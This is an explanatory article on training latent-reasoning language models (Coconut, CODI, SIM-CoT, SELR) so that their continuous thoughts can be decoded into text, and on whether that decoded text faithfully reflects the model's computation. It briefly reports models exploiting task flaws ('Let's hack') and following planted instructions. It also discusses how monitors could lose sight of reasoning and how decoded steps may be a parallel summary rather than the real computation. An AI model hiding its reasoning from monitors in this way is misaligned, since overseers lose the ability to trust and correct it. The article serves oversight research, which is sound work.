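# Decoding losses that keep continuous thoughts translatable into text

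## Continuous thoughts and why a decoding loss is added

A continuous thought is a hidden vector that a language model feeds back to itself, or generates, in place of a written reasoning step. Researchers train models to work this way largely because a few vectors take less time to compute than a page of text, but people can't read the vectors directly. A decoding loss is an extra training penalty meant to restore some of that legibility. It is low when a second network, the step decoder, can recover the written reasoning from the thoughts. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from small models doing school arithmetic, and it may not carry over to larger models or other tasks.

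### Hidden states, the output layer and chain of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at a position using the vectors at earlier positions. The last layer's output at a position is called the hidden state. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, it is a list of 768 numbers. The output layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W to score every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, written softmax(Wh). The model picks a token, adds it to the input and runs again.

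In chain of thought, a model writes reasoning steps before its answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) gives the example of a man who writes 20 pages a day and wants to finish three books of 400 pages each. The model writes 3×400=1200, then 1200/20=60, then the answer, 60 days. Once the model has written 1200, it can take that number in as input and divide it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written text as working memory. Within one run of the model, information only moves up through the layers, and only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

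Writing out reasoning steps gives small models a large gain in accuracy. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 with and without written steps. On GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, it solved 42.9% with the steps and 16.5% without them.

Training of this kind needs a great many worked solutions. The usual supply is GSM8K-Aug, which Yuntian Deng and colleagues built for *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). They showed GPT-4 five random problems from the GSM8K training set, asked for five new ones in the same format, and did this 80,000 times. Filtering left about 379,000 problems, and the version in later papers has about 385,000. An example that Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, reprint concerns a company with 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion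 and 10% a bonus. How many got neither? The stored reasoning is four equations and nothing else:

- 600×30/100=180
- 600×10/100=60
- 180+60=240
- 600−240=360

(The solution assumes that nobody got both, which isn't stated in the problem.) A second version keeps the explanatory sentences, but models tend to do worse on it, so most papers use the bare equations. In these papers, recovering a reasoning step usually means recovering one short line of arithmetic.

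### Replacing the written steps

Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, reasons without picking words. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The hidden state at that marker, h₁, skips the output layer and becomes the next input vector, in place of a token's embedding. The model runs again and produces h₂, which goes in after h₁, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. A second marker then switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer. The vectors h₁, h₂ and the rest are the continuous thoughts. Since no discrete choice interrupts the chain, gradients can flow back through all of it, and ordinary training can adjust every thought.

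It is less obvious what the training should adjust the thoughts towards, because there is no correct vector to imitate. Hao and colleagues tried training on only questions and answers, with the thoughts in between, and GPT-2 reached 14.4%, no better than without thoughts. Training worked when they started from written reasoning and removed it in stages, from the front, replacing each step with two thoughts. One of their GSM8K examples asks what John pays per year for lawn-mowing if the grass grows half an inch a month, he cuts it from 4 inches to 2, and each cut costs $100. The stages for that problem are as follows.

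| Stage | Thoughts after the question | Equations the model still writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12/4=3, 100×3=300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100×3=300 |
| Last | 6 | none, only the answer |

The loss at every stage covers only the remaining text. In stage 1, the two thoughts lower the loss if they help the model predict 2/0.5=4 and what follows, whether or not anyone could reconstruct 4−2=2 from them. Hao and colleagues state that the objective does not train the thoughts to compress the text they replaced. They consider this an advantage because the model is free to find better representations than language. The finished model solved 34.1% of the test problems, which closes about two thirds of the gap between answering at once and writing everything out. It used about a third as many tokens as the latter.

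CODI, from Shen and colleagues, gets rid of the stages. It relies on distillation, which means training one model (the student) to match another (the teacher). Here a single network plays both parts. As teacher it receives the question and learns to write the equations and the answer. As student it receives the same question, produces six thoughts, and learns to write the answer from there, with a small extra network adjusting each thought before it goes back in. A third term in the loss ties the two together at one position, the colon in the phrase "The answer is:". By the time the teacher reaches that colon it has all the written equations to draw on, and its hidden states there should reflect them. The third term measures the average absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon, layer by layer, and training moves only the student's side. The full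 objective is a weighted sum:

loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × difference at the colon

CODI's accuracy depends heavily on the matching term. On GPT-2, CODI solves 43.7% of GSM8K, about the same as the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues get from written steps, but only 24.5% without the matching term. They also had to cut the last equation from the teacher's text. When it was left in, the teacher could copy the result straight to the answer, so its hidden state at the colon carried less of the reasoning, and the student's accuracy fell to 31.7%. CODI trails written steps by more on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, 55.6% against 61.6%.

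Both methods use written reasoning heavily in training, but neither assigns a particular step to a particular thought. The training signal reaches the thoughts from later positions in the sequence, through the text that follows them in Coconut and through the colon in CODI.

### Reading the vectors

The simplest way to inspect a thought is to apply the output layer to it. A thought is a final hidden state h, which is what W normally takes as input, so one can compute softmax(Wh) and list the top-ranked words, even though the model never uses them. This is called output-layer reading, or the logit lens in interpretability research.

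It works surprisingly well on CODI. In one example from Shen and colleagues, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and six times as many on Tuesday, and his total through Wednesday is 41. The correct steps are 4×6=24, 4+24=28 and 41−28=13. The hidden state at the opening marker reads as 24. The six thoughts after it read as an exclamation mark, 28, more punctuation, 28, a closing bracket and 28 again, and the model then answers 13. Both intermediate results appear, with what looks like filler between them. Over all correctly answered problems, the readings matched the reference results 97.1% of the time when there was one intermediate result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found a similarly regular layout in a CODI model on three-step problems, with the two intermediate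 values in the third and fifth thoughts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for whole solutions. Their search starts from the final answer and works backwards, checking at each step whether the numbers it needs appear among the top ten words at some earlier position. Across Coconut and CODI models, it found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems, while solutions borrowed from other problems turned up at most 8% of the time. But the high figures depend on letting the search use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate falls to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. The thoughts mostly yield intermediate results, and plus and times signs rarely appear. A person who sees 30, 40 and 70 and has the question can guess that the model added the first two, but has to supply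 the plus sign. Because the method ranks single tokens, it also has trouble with numbers that span several tokens, and it could not recover a step like "this figure already includes tax". A step decoder avoids this problem by writing out a whole line.

Chains of thought help models score higher on tests, but people who want to oversee AI systems have also come to value them as a way to detect misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues, a large group from several AI companies and research institutes, point out that models which exploit a flaw in their task or follow a planted instruction often write in their reasoning that they are doing so, sometimes in words as plain as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can read this text and flag it. They think the method is worth protecting, although it is imperfect because a model can leave things out. They name reasoning in continuous vectors as one of the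 developments that could end it.

How much oversight would be lost is partly an empirical question. Ferreira and colleagues slipped the correct answer into questions as a user's opinion and tested whether a monitor could tell when this hint had changed the model's answer. On arithmetic, a written chain tends to reveal the change, since the final answer contradicted the last computed step in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 4% of the rest. But a monitor trained on output-layer readings of CODI's thoughts did about as well as one trained on written chains. On commonsense questions, neither kind of text helped much. Across tasks, the best monitor was usually a classifier on the model's internal activations. I would be cautious about generalizing from these results, because they come from a single billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned to take hints. A classifier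 also detects only the behaviour it was built to detect, while a person reading a chain of thought may notice something nobody was looking for.

### Two terms in one objective

A decoding loss acts on the thoughts directly. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, use one version of it, in which a single decoder takes each thought separately and writes out the matching step. The general form is simple:

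loss = answer loss + λ × decoding loss

answer loss = −log p(answer | question, thoughts)

decoding loss = −log q(written steps | thoughts)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, q is the probability the step decoder assigns to the reference steps, and λ is a weight the researcher chooses. The answer loss rewards the model for getting from the question and the thoughts to the right answer by any route. The decoding loss rewards thoughts from which the decoder can write out the reference steps. Its gradient flows back through the decoder and the thoughts into the model that produced them, so the model learns to produce thoughts that decode well. q depends only on the thoughts. If the decoder also had the question, it could multiply 3 by 400 itself, and its success would reveal little about the vector.

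Adding the decoding loss to the answer loss does not force the model to use the decodable content of its thoughts when it answers. The model predicts the answer from the question as well as the thoughts, so it can do well on both losses by working out the answer from the question and separately filling the thoughts with decodable equations. It is still likely to use a thought that holds an intermediate result, such as 1200, if it cannot easily recompute that result in the few layers before the answer. This argument is strongest for problems too hard to solve in one go, and it weakens as models grow. When Hao and colleagues trained models to answer GSM8K problems without writing out any steps, GPT-2 solved 16.5%, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 26.0%, and one with 8 billion solved 42.2%. GPT-2 reaches about 42% only when it writes out every step.

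### Decodability, reliance and faithful reading

A thought is decodable if the correct written step can be recovered from it. A model relies on its thoughts if changing them while keeping the question the same changes its answer. The usual test of reliance is a thought swap, which replaces the model's thoughts on one question with its thoughts on another.

The example of John and his three books is enough to separate the two. Suppose a model produces one thought for the first step, 3×400=1200, and then answers 60 days. The swap replaces this thought with the one the same model produces when the books have 500 pages each, where the first step gives 1500 and the answer is 75 days.

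In one possible model, the decoder correctly prints 3×400=1200 from the original thought and 3×500=1500 from the replacement, but the answer stays at 60 both times because the model computes it from the question and ignores the thought. This is decodability without reliance, where the decoded text is a parallel summary that the model has learned to produce correctly but that the answer does not depend on.

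Another model divides the number held in the thought by 20. Its answer changes from 60 to 75 after the swap, so it relies on the thought. But it stores the number in a form that the decoder never learned, so the decoder fails to translate the thought and prints 3+20=23.

A thought can also pass both tests and still mislead. Suppose one part of the vector holds 1200, which the decoder reads, and another part holds the finished answer, 60, which the model copies out. The decoder prints the correct step and a swap changes the answer, but changing only the 1200 to 1500 would leave the answer at 60. Decoded text is a faithful reading if it states the content through which the thought affects the answer, and this text does not.

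The distinction matters even for models that have no decoding loss. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found readable intermediate results in control models that never feed a hidden state back, and they argue that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise call their own evidence correlational. The distinction matters more with a decoding loss, which trains the model to produce the text that an overseer would take as evidence. When such a model answers correctly and its decoder prints the correct steps, the text may describe what the answer depends on, or it may be a parallel summary.

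## SIM-CoT: a training-time decoder for each thought

SIM-CoT assigns each written step to a particular thought and trains a decoder to recover the step from that thought alone. Wei and colleagues (ICLR 2026) developed it to stop a failure in Coconut's training. Readable thoughts were a side benefit, and most of their experiments measure accuracy.

### How Coconut's thoughts collapse

Coconut replaces each written step with a pair of thoughts, which Wei and colleagues call a latent. The standard Coconut model has three latents. Most problems in GSM8K-Aug take two to four steps and some take six or more, so extra latents should help. Accuracy did generally improve as the number rose from one to four, but with a fifth latent it dropped to 12.5%, below the 19.1% that GPT-2 gets in the same set of tests when it answers immediately.

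Some five-latent models train normally, while others collapse. The thoughts in a normal model are 28.34 apart on average, measured as the straight-line distance between vectors. In a collapsed model they are 4.21 apart, so they are nearly identical. They are also farther from the model's ordinary word embeddings, and their distance from the average embedding rises from about 28 to about 39.

Wei and colleagues then read each thought through the output layer and looked at its top eight words. These were a mix of numbers and operators in a working model, but almost all numbers in a collapsed one. A thought that holds 12 and 3 without an operator could stand for 15, 9, 36 or 4.

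The missing operators alone are weak evidence, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found them in working models either. The small distances between the vectors are stronger evidence, because nearly identical vectors are unlikely to encode different steps.

The diagnosis in the paper is that the thoughts collapse because Coconut's loss never specifies which thought should hold which step.

### One thought, one step

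SIM-CoT can be added to either Coconut or CODI. A training example goes through it as follows:

1. The model reads the question and produces K thoughts, feeding each one back in as the next input.
2. For each k from 1 to K, a decoder receives thought k as its first input vector and predicts the tokens of written step k. It does not see the question or the other thoughts.
3. The model writes the answer, using the question and all the thoughts.
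4. Training adds up the errors from the decoder and the answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce them.

The decoder has the same architecture as the model and its own weights. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of written step k, the losses are:

step loss for thought k = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | thought k, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

total loss = λ₁ × (sum of the K step losses) + λ₂ × answer loss

SIM-CoT applies the general decoding loss from the previous section to each step separately, so the decoder must produce each step from its own thought. The gradient again flows back into the model. Because each thought is also an input to the next, an error in decoding step 4 can change how the model forms thought 1.

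In the Coconut version, the model still learns in stages. Every three passes through the data, a latent replaces one more written step, and training continues for another 15 passes after the last replacement. Each latent in this version consists of two vectors, although the formulas treat it as one. The CODI version keeps CODI's three loss terms and adds the step losses.

Wei and colleagues print a GSM8K-Aug solution with four steps: 12×3=36, 9×2=18, 17×2=34 and 36+18+34=88. The decoder has to produce the first equation from thought 1, the second from thought 2, and so on. The table works out the loss for thought 1 with made-up probabilities, treating each number and sign as one token. The good decoder can recover the step from the thought, while the poor one gets almost nothing from it and has to guess among the four operators and many possible numbers.

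| Correct next token | Good decoder: probability | Loss | Poor decoder: probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| × | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| = | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole step | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.002 | 6.05 |

Both decoders do equally well on the last two tokens. During training, the decoder sees the correct earlier tokens of the step when it predicts the next one, so a decoder that can multiply can predict 36 from 12×3= without using the thought. The loss therefore puts much less pressure on the thought to encode the result than to encode 12, × and 3. When the decoder outputs 36, it may have computed that number itself rather than decoded it from the thought.

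The fourth step is more demanding because the decoder cannot see thoughts 1 to 3, so thought 4 has to supply 36, 18 and 34 by itself. The model could copy these numbers from the earlier thoughts, so that the thoughts build on one another like written steps, or it could work them out again from the question, and the step loss would be the same.

The equation for thought 4 also has the final answer, 88, on its right-hand side. SIM-CoT's decoded examples include this last equation, so the model may be able to simply copy the answer, a shortcut that Shen and colleagues had prevented in CODI.

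After training, the model runs without the decoder and needs no more compute than ordinary Coconut or CODI. Someone who wants to inspect the thoughts can reattach the decoder, but its text never goes back into the model. *LOTUS-aux*, a variant from *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), uses the same kind of training-time decoder on whole blocks of thoughts.

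### Accuracy and transfer

Wei and colleagues trained all their models on GSM8K-Aug. They tested them on the GSM8K test set and on three other datasets that the models had not trained on. GSM-Hard has the GSM8K questions with larger and less common numbers. MultiArith has problems that need several operations in the right order, and SVAMP has short problems reworded to catch models that rely on surface patterns. The transfer columns in the table show the average over these three datasets. All figures are percentages, and each arrow points from the base method's result to its result with SIM-CoT.

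| Model and base method | GSM8K | GSM8K, written reasoning | Transfer | Transfer, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 → 44.8 | 42.7 | 42.6 → 46.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0 → 42.6 | 42.7 | 48.0 → 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2 → 42.2 | 58.4 | 38.0 → 47.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 → 56.1 | 58.4 | 55.8 → 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8 → 62.3 | 71.5 | 62.1 → 62.8 | 62.1 |
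| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 → 64.1 | 71.7 | 64.4 → 65.2 | 62.6 |

GPT-2 scores 2.1 points higher with SIM-CoT than with written reasoning, and uses 12.2 tokens per problem instead of 27.6. On GSM8K, the larger models still score clearly higher with written reasoning, but SIM-CoT narrows the gap from 10.6 points to 7.6 at 8 billion parameters.

The transfer gains are uneven. Adding SIM-CoT to Coconut on the 1-billion-parameter Llama raises accuracy from 63.3% to 87.7% on MultiArith, but only from 43.7% to 43.9% on SVAMP. No model does well on GSM-Hard, where the best score, from written reasoning, is 17.0%. At 8 billion parameters, SIM-CoT transfers better than written reasoning, but so does plain CODI, which doesn't use the decoder.

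Later measurements cast doubt on the gain over CODI. The 52.7% baseline comes from Wei and colleagues' own training run, but Shen and colleagues had reported 55.6% for the same method and model. Ferreira and colleagues tested each team's released model and got 55.5% for CODI and 56.1% for SIM-CoT. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) got 55.57% and 56.03%, a difference of about six problems out of 1,319, which is well within chance. On GPT-2 they found CODI slightly ahead, 43.59% to 42.23%.

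SIM-CoT's gain over Coconut is larger, but later work has not always reproduced it either. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports 35.6% for Coconut and 35.9% for SIM-CoT at three latents, whereas the original SIM-CoT paper reports differences of eight or nine points.

### More latents and larger decoders

Because collapse was the original problem, it makes sense to vary the number of latents. Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2 with one to eight latents, or up to 16 vectors. SIM-CoT stayed ahead of Coconut on all four test sets and did not collapse. However, they report the best performance for each setting, which is a lenient measure of stability because a method that sometimes fails can still have a good best run.

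*Beyond Imitation* examines a different kind of stability by giving models more latents than the three they were trained with. Coconut and SIM-CoT both got steadily worse as latents were added. Coconut fell from 33.8% at five latents to 12.7% at twenty, and SIM-CoT fell from 31.3% to 15.1%. A decoding loss may therefore keep training from collapsing at a given length without teaching the model to use extra thoughts that have no corresponding steps.

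Wei and colleagues attached larger decoders to a CODI model with 1 billion parameters, and the next table shows the unexpected effect.

| Decoder | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 11.9 | 95.0 | 60.6 |
| 1 billion parameters | 56.1 | 12.7 | 96.2 | 61.5 |
| 3 billion | 50.4 | 11.6 | 95.6 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 50.0 | 11.7 | 94.2 | 56.8 |

On GSM8K, the model was slightly less accurate with either of the larger decoders than with no decoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that the 1-billion-parameter decoder works because it starts from the same network as the model and so already uses similar internal representations. A larger decoder needs an extra layer to convert between the model's representations and its own, which may make training harder. If they are right, an overseer cannot get better translations simply by training the model with a more capable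 decoder, at least not without losing some accuracy.

### Decoded examples and distances

The evidence that SIM-CoT can be used to read thoughts consists mainly of examples. In one, about a crop of 120 watermelons, the thoughts decode as 0.3×120=36, 120−36=84, 3/4×84=63 and 84−63=21, and the model answers 21. These are the steps a person would write, in the right order. Wei and colleagues show several similar cases and say the decoded steps consistently match the written solutions, but they do not report how often this happens across the test set.

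To keep the figures readable, Wei and colleagues also omit the thoughts that come after the model has reached the answer, which just repeat it. This is reasonable for presentation, but it hides the fact that the last few thoughts already contain the answer when the model starts to write. That matters for oversight because a model could copy the answer from there whether or not the earlier, more informative thoughts had contributed to it.

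The SIM-CoT paper also measures the average distance between thoughts, which is 32.81 in a five-latent model trained with SIM-CoT, compared with 28.34 in a normal Coconut model and 4.21 in a collapsed one. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) finds that the SIM-CoT versions of Coconut and CODI behave more stably from one thought to the next than the originals. These measurements show that the thoughts have not collapsed, but they are weak evidence of what the thoughts contain, since random vectors can also be far apart.

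The appendices contain more decoded examples, the distance measurements and the training details. None of the experiments changes a thought to see whether the answer changes too, so the paper provides evidence of decodability but does not test reliance.

Even the decodability looks weaker in an independent test. When Ferreira and colleagues ran SIM-CoT's decoder on arithmetic problems, the text often contained numbers from the right calculation but was noisy and repetitive. When they trained a SIM-CoT model on commonsense questions, with explanatory sentences as the steps, the decoder printed the same pattern, beginning with "People", for every thought. One would expect this if the decoder gets little information from the thought and defaults to a common opening for an explanation.

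The decoded text did not help their monitor detect the influence of hints either. They scored monitors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On SVAMP, a monitor given only SIM-CoT's final answers scored 0.78, one trained on output-layer readings scored 0.79, and one trained on the decoder's text scored 0.74. The fine-tuning on hints may have moved the model's thoughts away from the form the decoder had learned to read, which could explain the low score. But a deployed model could undergo similar fine-tuning, so this would still be a practical weakness.

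### Why better accuracy does not show reliance

The accuracy gains may arise because the model uses the decoded steps. If so, the decoder made the thoughts hold the right equations, and the model got more answers right by working from them. But the step loss changes more than the thoughts, so the same gains could arise in other ways.

The same weights read the question, produce the thoughts and write the answer. To make thought 1 decode as 12×3=36, training has to improve the layers that find 12 and 3 in the question and work out that they should be multiplied. These layers run again when the model writes its answer, so if they have become better at processing word problems, the answer can improve even if the model never attends to thought 1. Training on one task commonly helps with a related one when the two share weights.

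The decoder may also help by making the thoughts easier to train. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied GPT-2 models trained on the final answer alone. Most of the training signal went to the first thought, while the later ones received much weaker gradients and drifted away from the embeddings of written reasoning. A step decoder gives every thought its own strong signal. The resulting vectors could be more useful to the model for reasons unrelated to the equations a decoder can read in them. For example, they might store intermediate results in a form the decoder ignores.

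There is some evidence that gains of this size don't require a decoder. Cui and colleagues kept examples from Coconut's earlier training stages, with some steps still written out, in the later stages. GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.09% to 41.06%. This gain of about 7 points is most of the 8.2 points SIM-CoT adds to Coconut, and they achieved it without training the thoughts to be decoded into text.

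The results table also fits this explanation. SIM-CoT adds eight or nine points to Coconut's accuracy but much less to CODI's. In CODI, the same network also acts as the teacher, so it already practises writing out the equations, and its weights get much of the benefit that a step decoder might bring. Another possibility is that CODI's thoughts already hold the steps and so gain less from supervision of their content. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

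Chen and colleagues trained a single separate decoder on the frozen thoughts of several models and found that accuracy was higher where the decoder could recover more of the written steps. This result is useful for choosing a training method, but it has the same weakness as evidence of reliance, because good training can make a model more accurate and its thoughts more readable without one causing the other.

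Accuracy can even rise while reliance falls. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) followed Coconut through training on ProsQA, a set of puzzles that give a chain of made-up category facts and ask which of two categories something belongs to. They edited 405 puzzles so that the chain led to the other answer. During the second and third stages of training, GPT-2's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Among the puzzles it answered correctly, the share on which it switched to the new answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Replacing its thoughts with noise also came to affect its answers less.

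These models had no decoding loss, and Jin and colleagues found that supervising individual steps at the thought positions made the model more responsive to the edits late in training. So a method like SIM-CoT may well increase reliance, but this has to be measured directly because rising accuracy doesn't show that reliance has increased.

The available measurements suggest that SIM-CoT models' answers depend on their thoughts. GPT-2 solves 19.1% of GSM8K problems without reasoning and 44.8% with Coconut and SIM-CoT, which would be hard to explain if the thoughts contributed nothing. Cui and colleagues also found that adding heavy noise to the thoughts cut the Llama version's accuracy from 56.03% to 10.08%, although noise that strong destroys both decodable and undecodable content.

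Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) ran a more precise test in *SCIT*, using a GPT-2 model they trained in the style of SIM-CoT. At each position, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which it uses when processing later positions. Ding and colleagues copied these vectors between problems. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 red balls and 13 in total. Another problem leaves her with 11 red balls. If the thoughts carry the computation, copying the vectors from the second problem's thoughts into the first should change the answer to 11+8=19.

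Copying the values from two of the model's twelve layers made the expected new answer beat three alternatives in 96% to 99% of cases. Copying from a problem that shared only the target answer worked less well, which suggests that the model was not just picking up a finished answer. But when Ding and colleagues overwrote values in the later layers with ones from a random problem, the original answer still ranked first 60.6% of the time, compared with 21.1% in a similar CODI model. They conclude that these values can determine the SIM-CoT model's answer, but that there isn't enough evidence to call them necessary.

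This is evidence of reliance, but only on simple two-step problems in one small model. It does not show that the decoded text is faithful, because the copied values may include much that a step decoder misses. The thought swaps in *CALR* (2026), which give a model another problem's thoughts or one fixed set for every problem, have the same limit when used alone.

Testing the decoded text would require changing one step and checking whether the later steps and the answer change to match. In the watermelon problem, one could replace the first thought with one that decodes as 0.4×120=48 and let the model continue. The later thoughts should then decode as 120−48=72, 3/4×72=54 and 72−54=18, and the answer should be 18. If the decoded steps changed but the model still answered 21, they would be a summary running parallel to the computation that produces the answer.

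## SELR and RecGPT-V3: language models prompted to explain latent tokens

A step decoder can also be an ordinary language model that receives the thoughts inside a written prompt and explains them in words. This suits reasoning written in paragraphs rather than single equations. But a capable model that is also given the question can write plausible reasoning without using the thoughts. SIM-CoT avoided this by giving its decoder only a single thought.

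### Heima and its separate decoders

Heima is an early system of this kind that answers questions about images. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind CODI, describe it in *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model that writes a summary of the question, a caption for the image and its reasoning before it answers. They trained it to replace these three passages, one after another, with three special tokens. Its average accuracy over six tests fell from 61.1% to 58.0%, and on some tests it needed only 6% as many tokens.

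They then froze the model and trained three decoders with 8 billion parameters each, one for each special token. Each decoder receives a prompt that contains the hidden state at its token, repeats the question and asks for an explanation. It does not receive the image. In one example, the question is which brand a car belongs to and which visual cues indicate it. The caption decoder describes a black sports car with a logo like a cross in a circle. The question doesn't mention the car's colour or the logo's shape, so the hidden state probably carried some information from the image.

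Shen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely the decoded passages matched the originals, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). Summaries averaged 4.1, captions 2.7 and reasoning 3.2. The researchers say summaries scored high because they rely mainly on the question. The decoder had access to the question, so this score is poor evidence about the hidden state.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, object that a separately trained decoder may drift away from the model it is meant to explain. Heima's design partly supports this concern. No decoding loss shaped the model's hidden states, because the model was already frozen when the decoders were trained. The decoders also read the top layer's output at a special token. Coconut would feed that output back as the next input, but Heima feeds back the token's fixed embedding, and later positions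 use only the lower layers' states at that token. Overwriting the vector that the decoder reads would therefore not affect the answer.

### SELR's losses and training stages

Zhao and colleagues' own method, SELR (self-explainable latent reasoning), uses one network both to reason and to explain. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K-Aug and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the image questions that Heima used.

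To answer a question, the model produces thoughts and feeds them back, as in Coconut. To explain itself, it runs again with a prompt that asks for the reasoning encoded between two markers, and the thoughts go between the markers. This second run includes neither the question nor the image. SELR uses three losses:

answer loss = −log p(answer | image, question, thoughts)

full-chain loss = −log p(all written steps | decoding prompt, all thoughts)

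single-step loss = −log p(step i | decoding prompt, thought i)

Each loss is an average over the tokens of the target text, and all three use the same p because the same network computes them. The objective adds the answer loss to one of the two decoding losses. For the single-step loss, training picks one step at random from each example. Either all steps are equally likely, or each step is twice as likely as the one before it, which gives the steps of a three-step solution probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

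The single-step loss needs exactly one thought per written step, but at test time nobody knows how many steps a problem will take. Zhao and colleagues found it hard to train the model to stop by itself. For arithmetic they therefore use two stages:

1. For ten passes through the data, the number of thoughts matches the number of steps, and the model learns from the answer loss and the single-step loss.
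2. For five more passes, every problem gets six thoughts, and the full-chain loss replaces the single-step loss.

The finished arithmetic model translates its six thoughts together, so a person inspecting it gets a whole chain of equations but can't tell which thought holds which step. The image models keep the single-step loss throughout because every training example has the same three passages.

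Hiding the question from the decoder stops it from solving the problem directly, but the thoughts can also carry the question. In the image model, the first thought is trained to decode into a summary of what the question asks. GPT-4o rated these summaries at up to 4.30 out of 5, although the decoder never saw the question. A decoder that recovers the question from the thoughts could work out its own solution and output that.

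This route is practical in larger models. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025) trained a network to rebuild the input text from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On most of their factual tasks, a model given only the rebuilt text answered about as well as one given the activations.

### Accuracy and decoding quality

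The table gives the arithmetic results as percentages. The indented rows change one part of the method above them.

| Training method | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 64.06 | 66.67 | 98.33 |
| Coconut, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 30.83 | 36.33 | 80.00 |
| SELR, two stages | 42.46 | 49.67 | 81.67 |
| – all steps equally likely in stage 1 | 37.30 | 46.00 | 76.11 |
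| – no decoding loss in stage 1 | 37.98 | 52.67 | 76.11 |
| SELR, one stage, full-chain loss | 35.03 | 46.33 | 70.00 |
| – no decoding loss | 33.97 | 40.33 | 64.44 |

SELR scores 11.6 points higher on GSM8K than Coconut and 21.6 points lower than written reasoning. Its score is close to the 42.2% that SIM-CoT reached when added to Coconut with a Llama model of the same size, and well below CODI's 55.6%. Zhao and colleagues left CODI out of their comparison because it has no mechanism for decoding its thoughts, although reading those thoughts through the output layer recovers many of CODI's intermediate results.

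The paper attributes the gap between latent and written reasoning to length. Written solutions took more than 150 tokens, and cutting them off after six tokens reduced accuracy to 10.31%. This comparison is weak because a model that learned to write long solutions was never trained to fit its reasoning into six tokens.

The decoding loss helps less than the headline result suggests. In the one-stage version, it adds about one point on GSM8K (14 problems out of 1,319), but about six points on each of the other two tests. In the two-stage version, the single-step loss adds 4.5 points on GSM8K if late steps are more likely to be picked during training, and nothing if all steps are equally likely.

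Zhao and colleagues say that late steps deserve more practice because they are harder. Another possible reason is that the last equation contains the final answer, so choosing it more often could raise accuracy even if the earlier thoughts contributed little. SIM-CoT also leaves this shortcut open.

The advantage of the decoding loss is clearer in the image results. Average accuracy over six tests was 61.50% with the answer loss alone, between 63.31% and 63.72% with a decoding loss, and 62.86% for the original Qwen model.

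SELR's decoded passages also scored better than Heima's. On GPT-4o's five-point scale, the best SELR variant for each type of passage got 4.30 for summaries, 3.27 for captions and 3.42 for reasoning. Heima's scores are identical to the ones Shen, Wang and colleagues had published, so they come from different base models and a different test split. This makes the comparison loose, but SELR did well considering that its model is smaller and its decoder doesn't see the question. SELR and Heima scored almost the same on word overlap for the reasoning passage, which matters most for oversight.

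### Agreement scores as a proxy for faithfulness

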